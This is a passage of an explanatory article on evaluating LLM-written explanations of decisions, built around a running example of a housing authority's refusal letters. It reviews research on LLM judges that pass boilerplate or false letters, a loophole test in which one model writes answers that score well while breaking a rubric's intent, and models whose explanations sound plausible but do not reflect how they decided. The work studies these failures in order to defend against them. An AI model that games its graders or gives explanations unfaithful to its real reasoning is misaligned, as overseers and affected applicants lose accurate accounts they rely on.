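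In the two placebo experiments, readers in the electricity study did about as well with an explanation of the wrong forecast as with an explanation of the right one, while the image judges reacted strongly to a mismatch. One likely reason is that reasoning about a different chart obviously doesn't support the answer, whereas two explanations of the same household's electricity use can sound much alike.

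The image judges' reaction to empty text suggests that a judge could detect letter A. But in other settings, LLM judges have given credit to near-empty openings, so an authority can't assume that its own judge will reject them. Letter B is more dangerous because it gives specific but incorrect support for its conclusion.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was not easily swayed by explanations. It rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. The researchers ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, so these models might do better at higher ones. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejection of wrong ones by 25% in relative terms, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The effect varied between judges, and the first instruction made one small model slightly worse.

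### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A judge's verdict on a criterion should depend on the text being graded. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by trying to predict verdicts without the text. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade answers to medical questions from HealthBench against about 43,000 criteria. They then trained a classifier to predict, from the wording of a criterion alone, whether the judge had passed the answer.

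Most verdicts were the same, so a classifier could get high accuracy by always guessing the more common one. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on passes and the accuracy on failures, so always guessing the same verdict scores 0.5. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers. Criteria the judge marked as failed tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not".

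This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria, such as criterion 4 in the housing authority's rubric, are harder to meet than others. Anyone who knew which ones were hard could predict most of the verdicts from the rubric alone, even if the judge made no mistakes.

To rule out this explanation, Bagaria and colleagues had another model write two answers to the same question, one that met the criterion and one that broke it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Guessing at random on each answer would achieve this in 25% of pairs. When the researchers reversed the criterion but kept the answer the same, the verdict changed correctly in 16.8% or 32.2% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answer.

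Both the judge and the model that wrote the test pairs had only about 7 billion parameters, and some of the pairs may have been faulty despite the researchers' manual checks. The figures are probably a poor guide to the best current judges, but they show why an authority that uses a small judge should look at the pass rate for each criterion separately. If 99% of letters pass on one criterion, the letters may be very good, or the judge may pass almost anything.

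### A legal exam with two sets of marks

Karp and colleagues compared an LLM judge with expert examiners. Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must pass an exam that includes writing a decision in a fictional case. The researchers had three language models write decisions for the 2025 exam under its time limit. The official examiners graded the decisions, and so did GPT-4o, using the prompt described above. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

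| Author of the decision | Examiners' total | LLM judge's total | Examiners, legal provisions (of 30) | LLM judge, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The examiners failed all three decisions, while the LLM judge passed them all comfortably. The judge also understated how much they differed, putting 5 points between the best decision and the worst, compared with the examiners' 29.

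Nearly all the disagreement was about substance. The judge gave every decision 8 of the 10 points for language and style, while the examiners gave 7, 7 and 3. For legal provisions, the examiners found irrelevant citations, nonexistent articles and misapplied rules. The decisions also named a panel of three, although the case called for a single member. The answer key in the judge's prompt covered this point, but the judge still awarded at least 15 of the 20 points for the construction of the decision, so it evidently didn't compare the text with the key.

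Fluent legal writing impressed people too. The examiners admitted that the decisions looked valid at first glance, and they found the faults only when they read more closely.

Three texts and one judge are a very small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The examiners also knew that AI had written the decisions, which may have made them harsher. But even if they marked each decision 20 points too low for that reason, the judge's marks would still be 31 to 57 points too high.

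### Where judges agree with people

GPT-4o graded the exam very generously, but it could find concrete facts in legal texts. In the same study, Karp and colleagues asked models seven yes-or-no questions about the formalities in 101 procurement cases, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. GPT-4o answered correctly 97.7% of the time on average. Many of these questions were easy, though, and answering them is not the same as grading an explanation.

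Stronger judges have also agreed well with human graders when the criteria specified what to look for. Examples are the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues and the judge chosen by Shi and colleagues.

A criterion worth 30 points for "legal provisions" is much harder to apply, because the judge has to work out which provisions matter, whether the text applies them properly and how many points to deduct for each mistake. Omissions are especially easy to miss, and the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested did little better than chance at spotting incomplete grounds among correct decisions.

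For the housing authority, this suggests replacing "explains the reasons well" with separate questions about whether the letter states the family's assets, states the limit, and mentions the home. A judge can probably answer these reliably, but someone still has to know which questions are right for this case.

### Repairing the rubric

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as a measuring instrument that can be faulty even when the judge is good. They study rubrics that apply to many different prompts, as the housing authority's would. Their test for loopholes has three steps:

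1. One model reads a criterion and writes an answer that should score well while breaking its intent.
2. The judge scores the answer from 0 to 10.
3. Another model, which can't see the score, decides whether the answer really does break the criterion's intent.

An attempt succeeds if the score is at least 7 and the third model confirms the violation:

fool rate = successful attempts / all attempts

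On average, 46.4% of attempts on a criterion succeeded, equivalent to 232 out of 500, for the rubrics that PReMISE drew from data on people's preferences between answers.

To repair a criterion, a model studies cases that the judge got wrong and proposes changes from a fixed list. It can state when the criterion applies, name something that should earn no credit, cap the score if an essential part is missing, split the criterion, or replace an abstract quality with something a reader can observe. For criterion 4 of the housing rubric, a repaired version might give no credit for a figure from the file unless the letter also states the limit that the figure breaks. Letter B would then fail, but a version of B that invented a limit would still pass unless the judge had the rules to check it against.

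The program accepts a change only if it lowers the fool rate without making judges disagree more on a set of development cases. After the repairs, the average fool rate was 36.0%. Agreement among three judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the requirement to preserve agreement, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, and alpha fell to 0.488.

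This is a useful improvement, but more than a third of the attempts still succeeded with the main version. The rates are also uncertain, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model reported. The repairs did not make the judge better at predicting people's preferences between ordinary answers. It was right 65.0% of the time before the repairs and 64.9% after. A separate step, which removed criteria that didn't reliably favour the answers people preferred, raised its accuracy to 68.6%.

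Roy and colleagues also found that agreement between judges is a poor sign that a rubric is sound. Judges agreed slightly more (0.558) with one rival method's rubrics than with PReMISE's, but the rival's fool rate was 51.7%. Judges can easily share the same mistake. If three of them pass letter B because it includes a dollar figure, their agreement shows only that they read the rubric the same way.

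### Requiring the judge to cite evidence

Another remedy is to require the judge to cite evidence from the text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a three-stage system that does this. First, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which stays the same for every text. Next, the judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites the passage that supports the mark. A program checks the citation against the text. Finally, a statistical model learns from about 200 human-scored examples how to convert the checklist results into the scores people would give.

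For each quality in the rubric, the raw result is

result = sum of marks / (2 × number of items)

Suppose the checklist for a refusal letter covers the family's figure, the limit, and an account of how the grounds combine. Letter C would get 2, 2 and 0, for a score of 4/6, or about 0.67.

The researchers compared RULERS scores with human scores on student essays, summaries, essays by learners of English, and short texts written from structured data. The table shows agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, the measure used in the study of student reflections, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The direct scoring column gives results for a judge that reads the rubric and assigns a score, after the same kind of adjustment to the human scale.

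| Texts | Direct scoring, adjusted | RULERS without evidence | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.345 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Texts from structured data | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The full system clearly beats direct scoring on both kinds of essay, and the adjustment alone can't explain the gain, because both methods used it. The requirement to cite evidence contributes only a small part. Removing it lowered agreement on all four sets of texts, but by 0.02 to 0.05, and none of these differences is large compared with its margin of error. With two Llama models as judges, a simpler checklist method did better than the full system on the summaries.

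Requiring a judge to cite evidence may still be worthwhile, because it lets a person check the verdict quickly. It should also help with a common error found by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a judge credits an answer with something it never states. Letter A, for example, doesn't state the asset limit, so a judge that had to quote the limit from the letter would find nothing to cite.

But the program only confirms that the cited passage is in the letter. For letter B, the judge can cite "your household income of $48,000 is too high" and pass the check, even though the statement is false.

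The final stage also depends on the human scores being worth copying. In the pension experiment, people were as satisfied with placebos as with explanations that taught them something. A judge adjusted to match ratings like those would agree more with people but be no better at detecting boilerplate. An authority that wants to use this method should therefore collect its 200 scores from caseworkers who have the rules and the file in front of them.

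## Changing the case to see whether the explanation and the decision follow

A family that relies on letter C learns what the letter left out only by applying again. An evaluator can test for such omissions on a computer before the letter is sent. Three tests do this by changing something about the case and checking the explanation or the decision.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | Procedure | The explanation fails if |
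|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | The explanation and the files of other refused applicants | Attach the explanation to another file | It still fits, although the authority refused that applicant on other grounds |
| Irrelevant change | The case, the explainer and a fact that should not matter, such as a name | Change that fact, keep the decision, and have the explainer write again | Its content or detail changes more than it would after a harmless rewording |
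| Recourse | The case, the decision function and a list of the facts the explanation cites | Try every permitted change to the cited facts and run the decision function each time | Every run ends in a refusal |

### Moving the explanation to another case

The transplant test applies the definition of boilerplate directly. Suppose the authority also refuses some neighbours, who earn $75,000, have $20,000 in assets and rent their home. Letter A fits them too, so it fails the test. Letters C and D don't fit, because the neighbours' assets are well under the limit.

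If the neighbours had $145,000 in assets, letter C would fit them once its figure was updated. It should fit, because the authority would have refused both families for the same reason. The evaluator has to update the figures in any case, because otherwise an explainer could pass by copying the family's income and assets into letter A, which would then match nobody else's file.

The evaluator should also first check each letter against its own file. Letter B gives the neighbours' income, so it is false of the family that received it.

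Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, offers a way to put a number on this. If a statement is true of a share μ of all cases, then, with logarithms to base 2,

informativeness = −log₂ μ

Suppose that of 100 refused applicants, 50 have too many assets, 50 own a suitable home, and 25 are in both groups. Letter A is true of all 100 and scores 0. The ground in letter C scores 1, and the two grounds in letter D together score 2. The honest letter from the month with no homes also scores 0. A low score therefore means the text doesn't distinguish one case from another, and the cause may be the decision rather than the letter.

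Denamganaï's experiment shows how an easy version of the test can mislead. A system describes a language model's internal state in English, and a companion model scores how well a description matches a state. The companion model scored the right description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored the right description above a copy with one claim falsified in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than guessing. An evaluator of refusal letters should therefore include cases that differ only slightly, such as a family identical to this one except for having $90,000 in assets. A judge that rates letter D as fitting that family isn't checking each ground.

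An earlier attempt at scoring, *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023), separated the information an explanation carries about the input from the information it carries about the answer. The two scores were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.04. Text that clearly belongs to one file may still reveal little about the decision. (Researchers also use transplanted explanations as placebos, but they do that to test readers.)

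### Changing a fact that should not matter

For the second test, the evaluator might change only the family's surname and have the explainer write the letter again. The authority's rules don't mention names, so the new letter should give the same grounds in the same detail. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this cue invariance. Let X be the evidence, C the irrelevant cue, r the decision, e the explanation and φ some measurable feature of it, such as the number of grounds. Then

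P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The first line requires the decision to be independent of the cue, and the second requires the same of the explanation, on average.

Tapwal and colleagues tried this on five small LLM judges that compared pairs of summaries. The cue was a label stating what kind of software had written each summary. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the judges' explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are hard to take at face value because texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5 by the paper's formula, so two explanations of the same verdict would have to differ more than unrelated texts do.

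Tapwal and colleagues describe invariance as necessary but not sufficient, and letter A shows why. An explainer that sends it to everyone passes perfectly even though the letter is empty, because the test only detects unequal explanations.

### Identical applicants, different explanations

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on explanations of decisions. The study used 80 templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each template produced two prompts that differed only in a sign of the person's gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. Each prompt stated the decision, so the model only had to explain it. Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) produced 400 pairs of explanations.

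Software then measured eight features of each explanation and recorded the difference within each pair, ignoring which person had the higher value. Cohen's d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Feature | Average difference | Median difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 29.9 | 13.5 | 0.46 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
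| Tone, from −1 to +1 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Hedging ("might", "unclear") | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.81 |
| Reading level in school grades | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.59 |
| Share of specialist terms | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.77 |
| Dependence on the decision | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

All eight differences were highly significant, with effects ranging from small to large by the usual conventions. But the design made significance almost inevitable, because it averaged absolute differences. These can't be negative, so any variation in wording pushes the average above zero.

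Suppose names had no effect, and the differences were pure noise that followed a bell curve centred on zero. Without their signs, these differences would still give

d = √(2/π) / √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 1.32

which is larger than any value in the table. The effect sizes are therefore no evidence that names matter.

Signed differences are more useful. Women's explanations were 17.3 words longer than men's on average and gave 1.25 more reasons. Muslim applicants received 1.55 fewer reasons than Christian ones, although this comes from only 40 pairs built on eight templates. None of the signed differences by race was significant, and the data show no general pattern like the paper's opening illustration, in which a white man gets a detailed rejection and a Black woman a curt one. Of the 25 signed comparisons that Veldanda lists, four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about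 one.

Qwen3's explanations for the two people in a pair differed in length by 74.0 words on average, compared with 12.6 for Llama's. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. That would be alarming in a real hiring system, but it could be an artefact of the study's design. The study capped every response at 512 tokens (pieces of words) and then deleted Qwen3's preliminary reasoning, so long reasoning might have left little room for the explanation.

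Veldanda also told the two models with the largest differences either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or hedging.

Both instructions did reduce the last difference in the table, by 78% to 95%. To measure how much an explanation depended on the decision, Veldanda had the model justify the opposite decision too, and calculated how much the two texts differed. If a model's case for hiring someone reads much like its case for rejecting them, the text is probably boilerplate. The instructions may have made the explanations depend on the decision equally for everyone, or made them equally generic. As Veldanda acknowledges, the measure can't show which happened, and no human readers checked.

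### How much would have changed anyway

The hiring study needed a baseline for how much explanations vary when nothing important changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a baseline can matter. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answers 14.9% of the time, and rewording a single sentence without changing its meaning changed them 14.1% of the time. Without the rewording figure for comparison, the first result would look like gender bias.

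Their method compares, for each case,

extra change = change after the swap − change after a harmless rewording

and tests whether the average is above zero. The rewording has to alter about the same share of the text as the swap, because bigger edits tend to cause bigger changes. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier medical study in this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. The method can still find real bias. In a task where models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, it found a clear effect of gender.

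Two audits from late 2026 use other controls. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) adds a set of applications that all have names from one demographic group and differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. It also plants disparities to check that the audit can detect them before it accepts a result of no effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. It cites work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of such repeats.

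These studies measured decisions, but explanations probably vary even more, because a model can word the same reason in many ways. For each surname it tests, the housing authority should have the explainer write several letters from the original file, several from a version reworded without changing its meaning, and several from the file with the new name. It should compare the reasons the letters give before it counts their words.

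### Same decision, different weights

Unequal explanations can also be accurate reports of unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, looked for such treatment in the decision system itself. They trained small neural networks on credit and income data. Their "explanations" are estimates of how much each fact raised or lowered the score, much like a SHAP table, rather than text.

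For each applicant, they found a real applicant from the other group with similar finances and the same true outcome. They then scaled the two lists of estimates to length 1, which gives g and g′, and computed

inconsistency = ½ |g − g′|

The score is 0 if the facts carried the same relative weight for both applicants and 1 if they had exactly opposite effects. If income and assets have weights of 0.8 and 0.6 for one applicant and 0.6 and 0.8 for the other, the score is about 0.14.

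Popoola and Sheppard were most interested in pairs who received the same decision through different reasoning, because checks on outcomes can't reveal them. On a standard set of 1,000 German loan records, an ordinary network treated 68% of people this way. Three methods that aim to equalise outcomes between groups raised the figure to about 90%, while adding a penalty for inconsistency during training lowered it to 17%. On US mortgage data from 2024, the penalty lowered the figure from 51% to 1%.

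The penalty targets the same score that the researchers used to judge success, so a large improvement is not surprising. The matched applicants also differed in other respects, so some of the inconsistency may be legitimate. Comparing them with equally close matches from the same group would show how much of it is due to group membership. Still, if the housing authority used a score like this, two similar families could receive letters with different reasons, and both letters could be accurate. An evaluator who noticed the difference would need to examine the scoring system before blaming the explainer.

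### Changing the facts the explanation cites

The third test comes closest to what the family will do with its letter. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, defines recourse validity and measures it exactly. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts the explanation gives as reasons.
2. A program removes any that define the request itself. A student who asks for one kind of grant and can only get another hasn't obtained what they asked for.
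3. The program tries every combination of values for the remaining facts and leaves the rest of the case alone.
4. It runs the decision function on each combination. The explanation is recourse-valid if at least one combination leads to approval.

In symbols, let x be the case, D the decision function and Δ the cited facts left after step 2. Then

RV = 1 if some case y has D(y) = approve and matches x on every fact outside Δ

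and RV = 0 otherwise. For the four letters, the most favourable changes give these results.

| Letter | Facts cited | Best possible change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | Undefined |
| B | Income | Any income up to $60,000 | Refused |
| C | Assets | Assets of $100,000 or less | Refused, because of the home |
| D | Assets and home | Assets of $100,000 or less, and no suitable home | Approved |

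Letter A has no score because it cites nothing anyone could change. Arunkumar's rates exclude such explanations, so an authority that copied the method would need to count them as failures or catch them with another test. Otherwise an explainer could raise its average by writing more boilerplate.

### Why one true reason can fail

Arunkumar predicts letter C's failure from the rules alone. A set of facts counts as a reason if it guarantees a refusal however the other facts change, and no smaller part of the set does. The family's case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason.

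If the explanation cites none of the facts in a reason for refusal, changing the cited facts leaves that reason intact, and it still guarantees a refusal. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts leads to approval, the uncited facts together must guarantee the refusal, so they contain a whole reason that the explanation missed. Arunkumar presents this as a restatement of a known result in logic.

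An explanation that gives only one of two reasons can offer recourse if the reasons share a fact, but not otherwise. Suppose the authority applied its limits on assets and home ownership only to people without a local job. The reasons would then be {no local job, assets} and {no local job, home}. A letter that gave the first in full would offer recourse, because getting a local job would remove both reasons.

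Arunkumar turned seven real rule systems into programs. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for US public programmes. The table counts possible combinations of facts, so the figures are not rates among real applicants. The last two columns are shares of the refusals with two or more reasons.

| Rule system | Refusals | With two or more reasons | No single reason is enough | No recourse at all |
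|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document sharing | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% | 15% |
| Code repository | 336 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Approved software sources | 448 | 192 | 100% | 0% |
| Privileged software | 276 | 56 | 100% | 0% |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% | 45% |
| Federal student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% | 86% |

In six of the seven settings, when a decision has several reasons, an explanation that gives only one of them almost never tells the person enough to change the outcome. The code repository is the exception because all its reasons share a fact about the user's role. The public housing rules provide a real version of letter C. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained a refusal by citing the $100,000 asset limit and the correct regulation, but the applicant was also ineligible because they owned a suitable home.

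### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar drew 60 refusals from each system, half of them with several reasons, and had 20 models explain them. The models ranged from one with 8 billion parameters to frontier models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model received the rules and the decision, and answered each prompt five times. This produced 141,750 explanations across several versions of the instructions. Arunkumar labelled 200 of them by hand, and the automatic verdict on recourse matched the verdict from those labels 95% of the time.

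For refusals with one reason, citing a true reason predicted recourse very well, with an AUROC of 0.93 among the 11 small open models. For refusals with several reasons, the AUROC was 0.49, the same as guessing, both among those models and across all 20. In the code repository, where the reasons share a fact, it was 0.78, as the theory would suggest. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, acting on 37% would have left the applicant refused.

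The share of explanations that gave recourse fell steeply as the number of reasons increased. The second column shows the results with instructions to state every rule behind the refusal.

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with extended reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
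| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Frontier models have nearly solved the problem for a family with two grounds against it. The results in the last row are less reassuring, although those models ran at low or default reasoning effort. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% on these cases, GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

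Models also need to be given the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study, fell from 97% to 58% on refusals with several reasons, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An authority that gives its explainer only the file and the outcome will probably get many letters like C.

### Asking a judge the right question

Arunkumar gave three LLM judges the case, the rules and an explanation, and asked for three ratings from 1 to 5. Each judge rated 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several reasons. The table shows how well each rating identified the explanations that gave recourse, measured by AUROC.

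| Judge | Are the reasons correct? | Would acting on them work? | How good is it overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5 when asked about correctness. They were right not to mark down letters like C for correctness, since the reasons in them are true. The two stronger judges did very well when asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would lead to approval. The authority could switch its own judge's prompt to this second question in a minute.

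The ratings for overall quality look almost as good, but the judges gave them right after answering the question about acting on the reasons. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate prompt, its AUROC on a smaller sample fell from 0.94 to 0.89. An authority also couldn't have known in advance that the third judge, Qwen3.8-27B, would answer the second question unreliably. Arunkumar could tell only by comparing its ratings with the exact test.

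### Better instructions, and advice that works as written

Adding a sentence to the instructions that asked for every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had given recourse less than 90% of the time. The gains on refusals with several reasons ranged from 14 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 61 for Gemma-3-12B, which went from 23% to 84%. Frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The letters also became less precise. The small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant to the refusal.

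Asking three small models what the person would need to change made almost no difference. Giving them a computed list of every reason worked best, raising recourse validity to 95% on average. An authority with a rule engine can compute such a list, so the model only has to put it into words.

Recourse validity is still a generous standard, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar therefore had a model extract the specific changes that explanations proposed, and ran the decision function on those. When the same three small models wrote advice on what to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but the advice worked as written only 17% to 21% of the time. Among the recourse-valid explanations, it worked 59% to 64% of the time.

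In a wider group of 13 models writing to the applicant, the advice worked between 8% and 56% of the time. The group included two of the frontier companies' cheaper models but none of the strongest. Nobody checked this second extraction by hand, so these figures are less certain than the others.

Letter D is valid, but it only names the two facts that stand in the family's way and gives no advice. If they sell the home, the money from the sale may count as assets and put them back over the limit. The test misses this because it treats each fact as something the family can change without affecting the others.

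### Where the recourse test stops working

The test needs a decision function that a program can run. The housing rules provide one, as long as somebody has already decided which homes count as suitable. If a language model made the decision, the evaluator can only run the model again on the changed file, and the model may give different answers on the same facts. Researchers make such changes to study a model's reasons, but that is a separate question from whether the applicant can do anything to get a different decision.

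An explanation can also pass by citing everything. A letter that cited the family's income, assets, home, household size and length of residence would be recourse-valid, because the list includes the two facts that matter. Arunkumar therefore also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to at least one reason. Letter D scores 2/2 and the padded letter 2/5. An authority that rewarded only recourse validity in training would probably get very long lists.

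An explanation can also pass without being complete. About 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete, because an explanation passes if it cites one fact from each reason, even if the reason has other parts. A lawful notice can also fail. The CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a credit applicant is sensible for readability, but an applicant with six independent grounds for refusal could fix the four listed and still be refused.

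Some refusals allow no recourse. US public housing rules permanently bar people with certain convictions, so changing their savings won't help. When Arunkumar also held fixed the facts that an applicant can't reasonably change, no change to the remaining facts could reverse 86% of the public housing refusals with several reasons. The test does not score these cases. The most useful letter would tell the applicant that reapplying won't help and explain how to appeal if the record is wrong. Arunkumar did not measure whether models write such letters.

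## Testing whether the explanation reflects how the model decided

The recourse test compares a letter with the authority's rules. But when the model that writes the letter also made the decision, it may not have followed those rules. To find out whether the model acted on the reasons it gives, an evaluator has to run experiments on it.

### Why reading the letter can't settle it

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction that most later work on this problem uses. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that researchers often confused the two, and that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

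The housing case shows why even very careful reading can't establish faithfulness. One model could apply the authority's three rules, while another refuses everyone with this family's surname and approves everyone else. Both could refuse the family and write letter D, word for word. A reader with the letter, the file and the rules would have the same material in both cases, so they would have to reach the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of the models. A stronger LLM judge would have the same problem.

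Checking the letter against the right answer also doesn't show how the model decided. Letter B attributes the decision to an income that is within the limit, so it is a bad justification. But if the model misread the limit as $40,000, letter B is a faithful account of a bad decision, and the authority would learn more from it than from a correct letter that hid the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against measuring faithfulness with human ratings of explanations or with correct answers supplied by people, because both favor explanations that match what people think the model should have done.

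Explanations can even become more plausible to people while becoming less faithful to the model's behaviour. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would flip. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt told a model to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the answer less often.

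Jacovi and Goldberg also thought a strict yes-or-no standard was unworkable. An explanation approximates the model's computation and leaves part of it out, so it is always possible to find an input where the two diverge. They called for graded measures instead, and several of the tests below provide one.

### Inserting a word that flips the decision

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a simple test:

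1. The model gives an answer.
2. A program inserts a word or short phrase into the input.
3. If the answer changes, the program looks for the inserted words in the model's new explanation.
4. If none of them appear, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one case, the model had to decide how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" related to a description of a musician in a black suit. It answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the program changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction". That was reasonable, since the suit was black, but the new explanation was that a man is not a tall person, which has nothing to do with the colour.

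Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5-base, a small model by current standards, on three datasets. They inserted words both at random and with a trained editing model, and found a failure of this kind for 31% to 59% of the test cases. The program tried several words in several places and needed only one failure, so a longer search would probably have found more, and the figures shouldn't be read as the share of explanations that were unfaithful. An inserted word can also change the model's decision indirectly, by shifting its focus to another part of the text, though the researchers expected this to be rare.

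The housing authority could run the same test by taking the file of a family that the model approves and adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the applicant's sister lives abroad. If the model now rejects the family and its letter gives the family's assets as the reason, the letter has left out the remark that changed the decision.

An explainer can pass this test without explaining anything, though. A letter that copies out the whole file will mention every inserted word.

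### Comparing mentions with effects

The remedy is to look at the edits that made no difference too. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied a correlational version of the test. For each edit, let I be 1 if the decision flips and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the new explanation mentions the edit and 0 otherwise. Their score, phi-CCT (CCT stands for correlational counterfactual test), is the correlation between the two:

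phi-CCT = corr(E, I)

Suppose the authority makes 100 edits and gets these results.

| | Letter mentions the edit | Letter doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision flips | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Decision stays the same | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The original test uses only the first row and gives 16/20, or 80%. The correlation uses the whole table:

phi = (16 × 56 − 4 × 24) / √(20 × 80 × 40 × 60) = 800 / 1,960 ≈ 0.41

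An explainer that copies the whole file into every letter mentions all 20 edits that mattered and all 80 that didn't, so the top of the fraction is 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0. One that sends letter A every time mentions none of them, so the top is 0 × 80 − 20 × 0 = 0. The bottom is also 0 in both cases, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but neither explainer gets credit. An explainer that mentions a random 40% of edits would be expected to mention 8 of the 20 and 32 of the 80, which again gives 0. To score above zero, an explainer has to mention edits that mattered at a higher rate than edits that didn't.

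The score depends on how often the edits matter, a flaw that an authority could easily overlook. Random insertions rarely matter. On one of the three datasets that Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the authority's explainer still mentioned 80% of the edits that mattered and 30% of the others, but only 20 edits in 1,000 mattered, phi would fall from 0.41 to 0.15 even though the explainer was no worse.

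Siegel and colleagues therefore also propose F-AUROC, which is the AUROC obtained by using an explanation's mention of an edit to predict whether that edit matters. An explainer with those two rates scores (1 + 0.8 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.75, no matter how rare the important edits are. The full version combines results from prompts that ask for shorter and longer explanations, so a model doesn't lose points just for being brief or thorough.

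Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more accurate models scored better on every measure of faithfulness. The questions were about common sense, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones people would accept. They warn that results on such questions could overstate faithfulness when the real reason is one people would object to, such as a surname.

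These tests also count a word as mentioned wherever it appears. A letter that greets the family by name would count as mentioning the surname, so the authority would have to remove the greeting before scoring.

### Predicting what the model will do with other cases

Families read their letters partly to work out what the model would decide if their circumstances changed. Simulatability measures how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's decisions on other cases.

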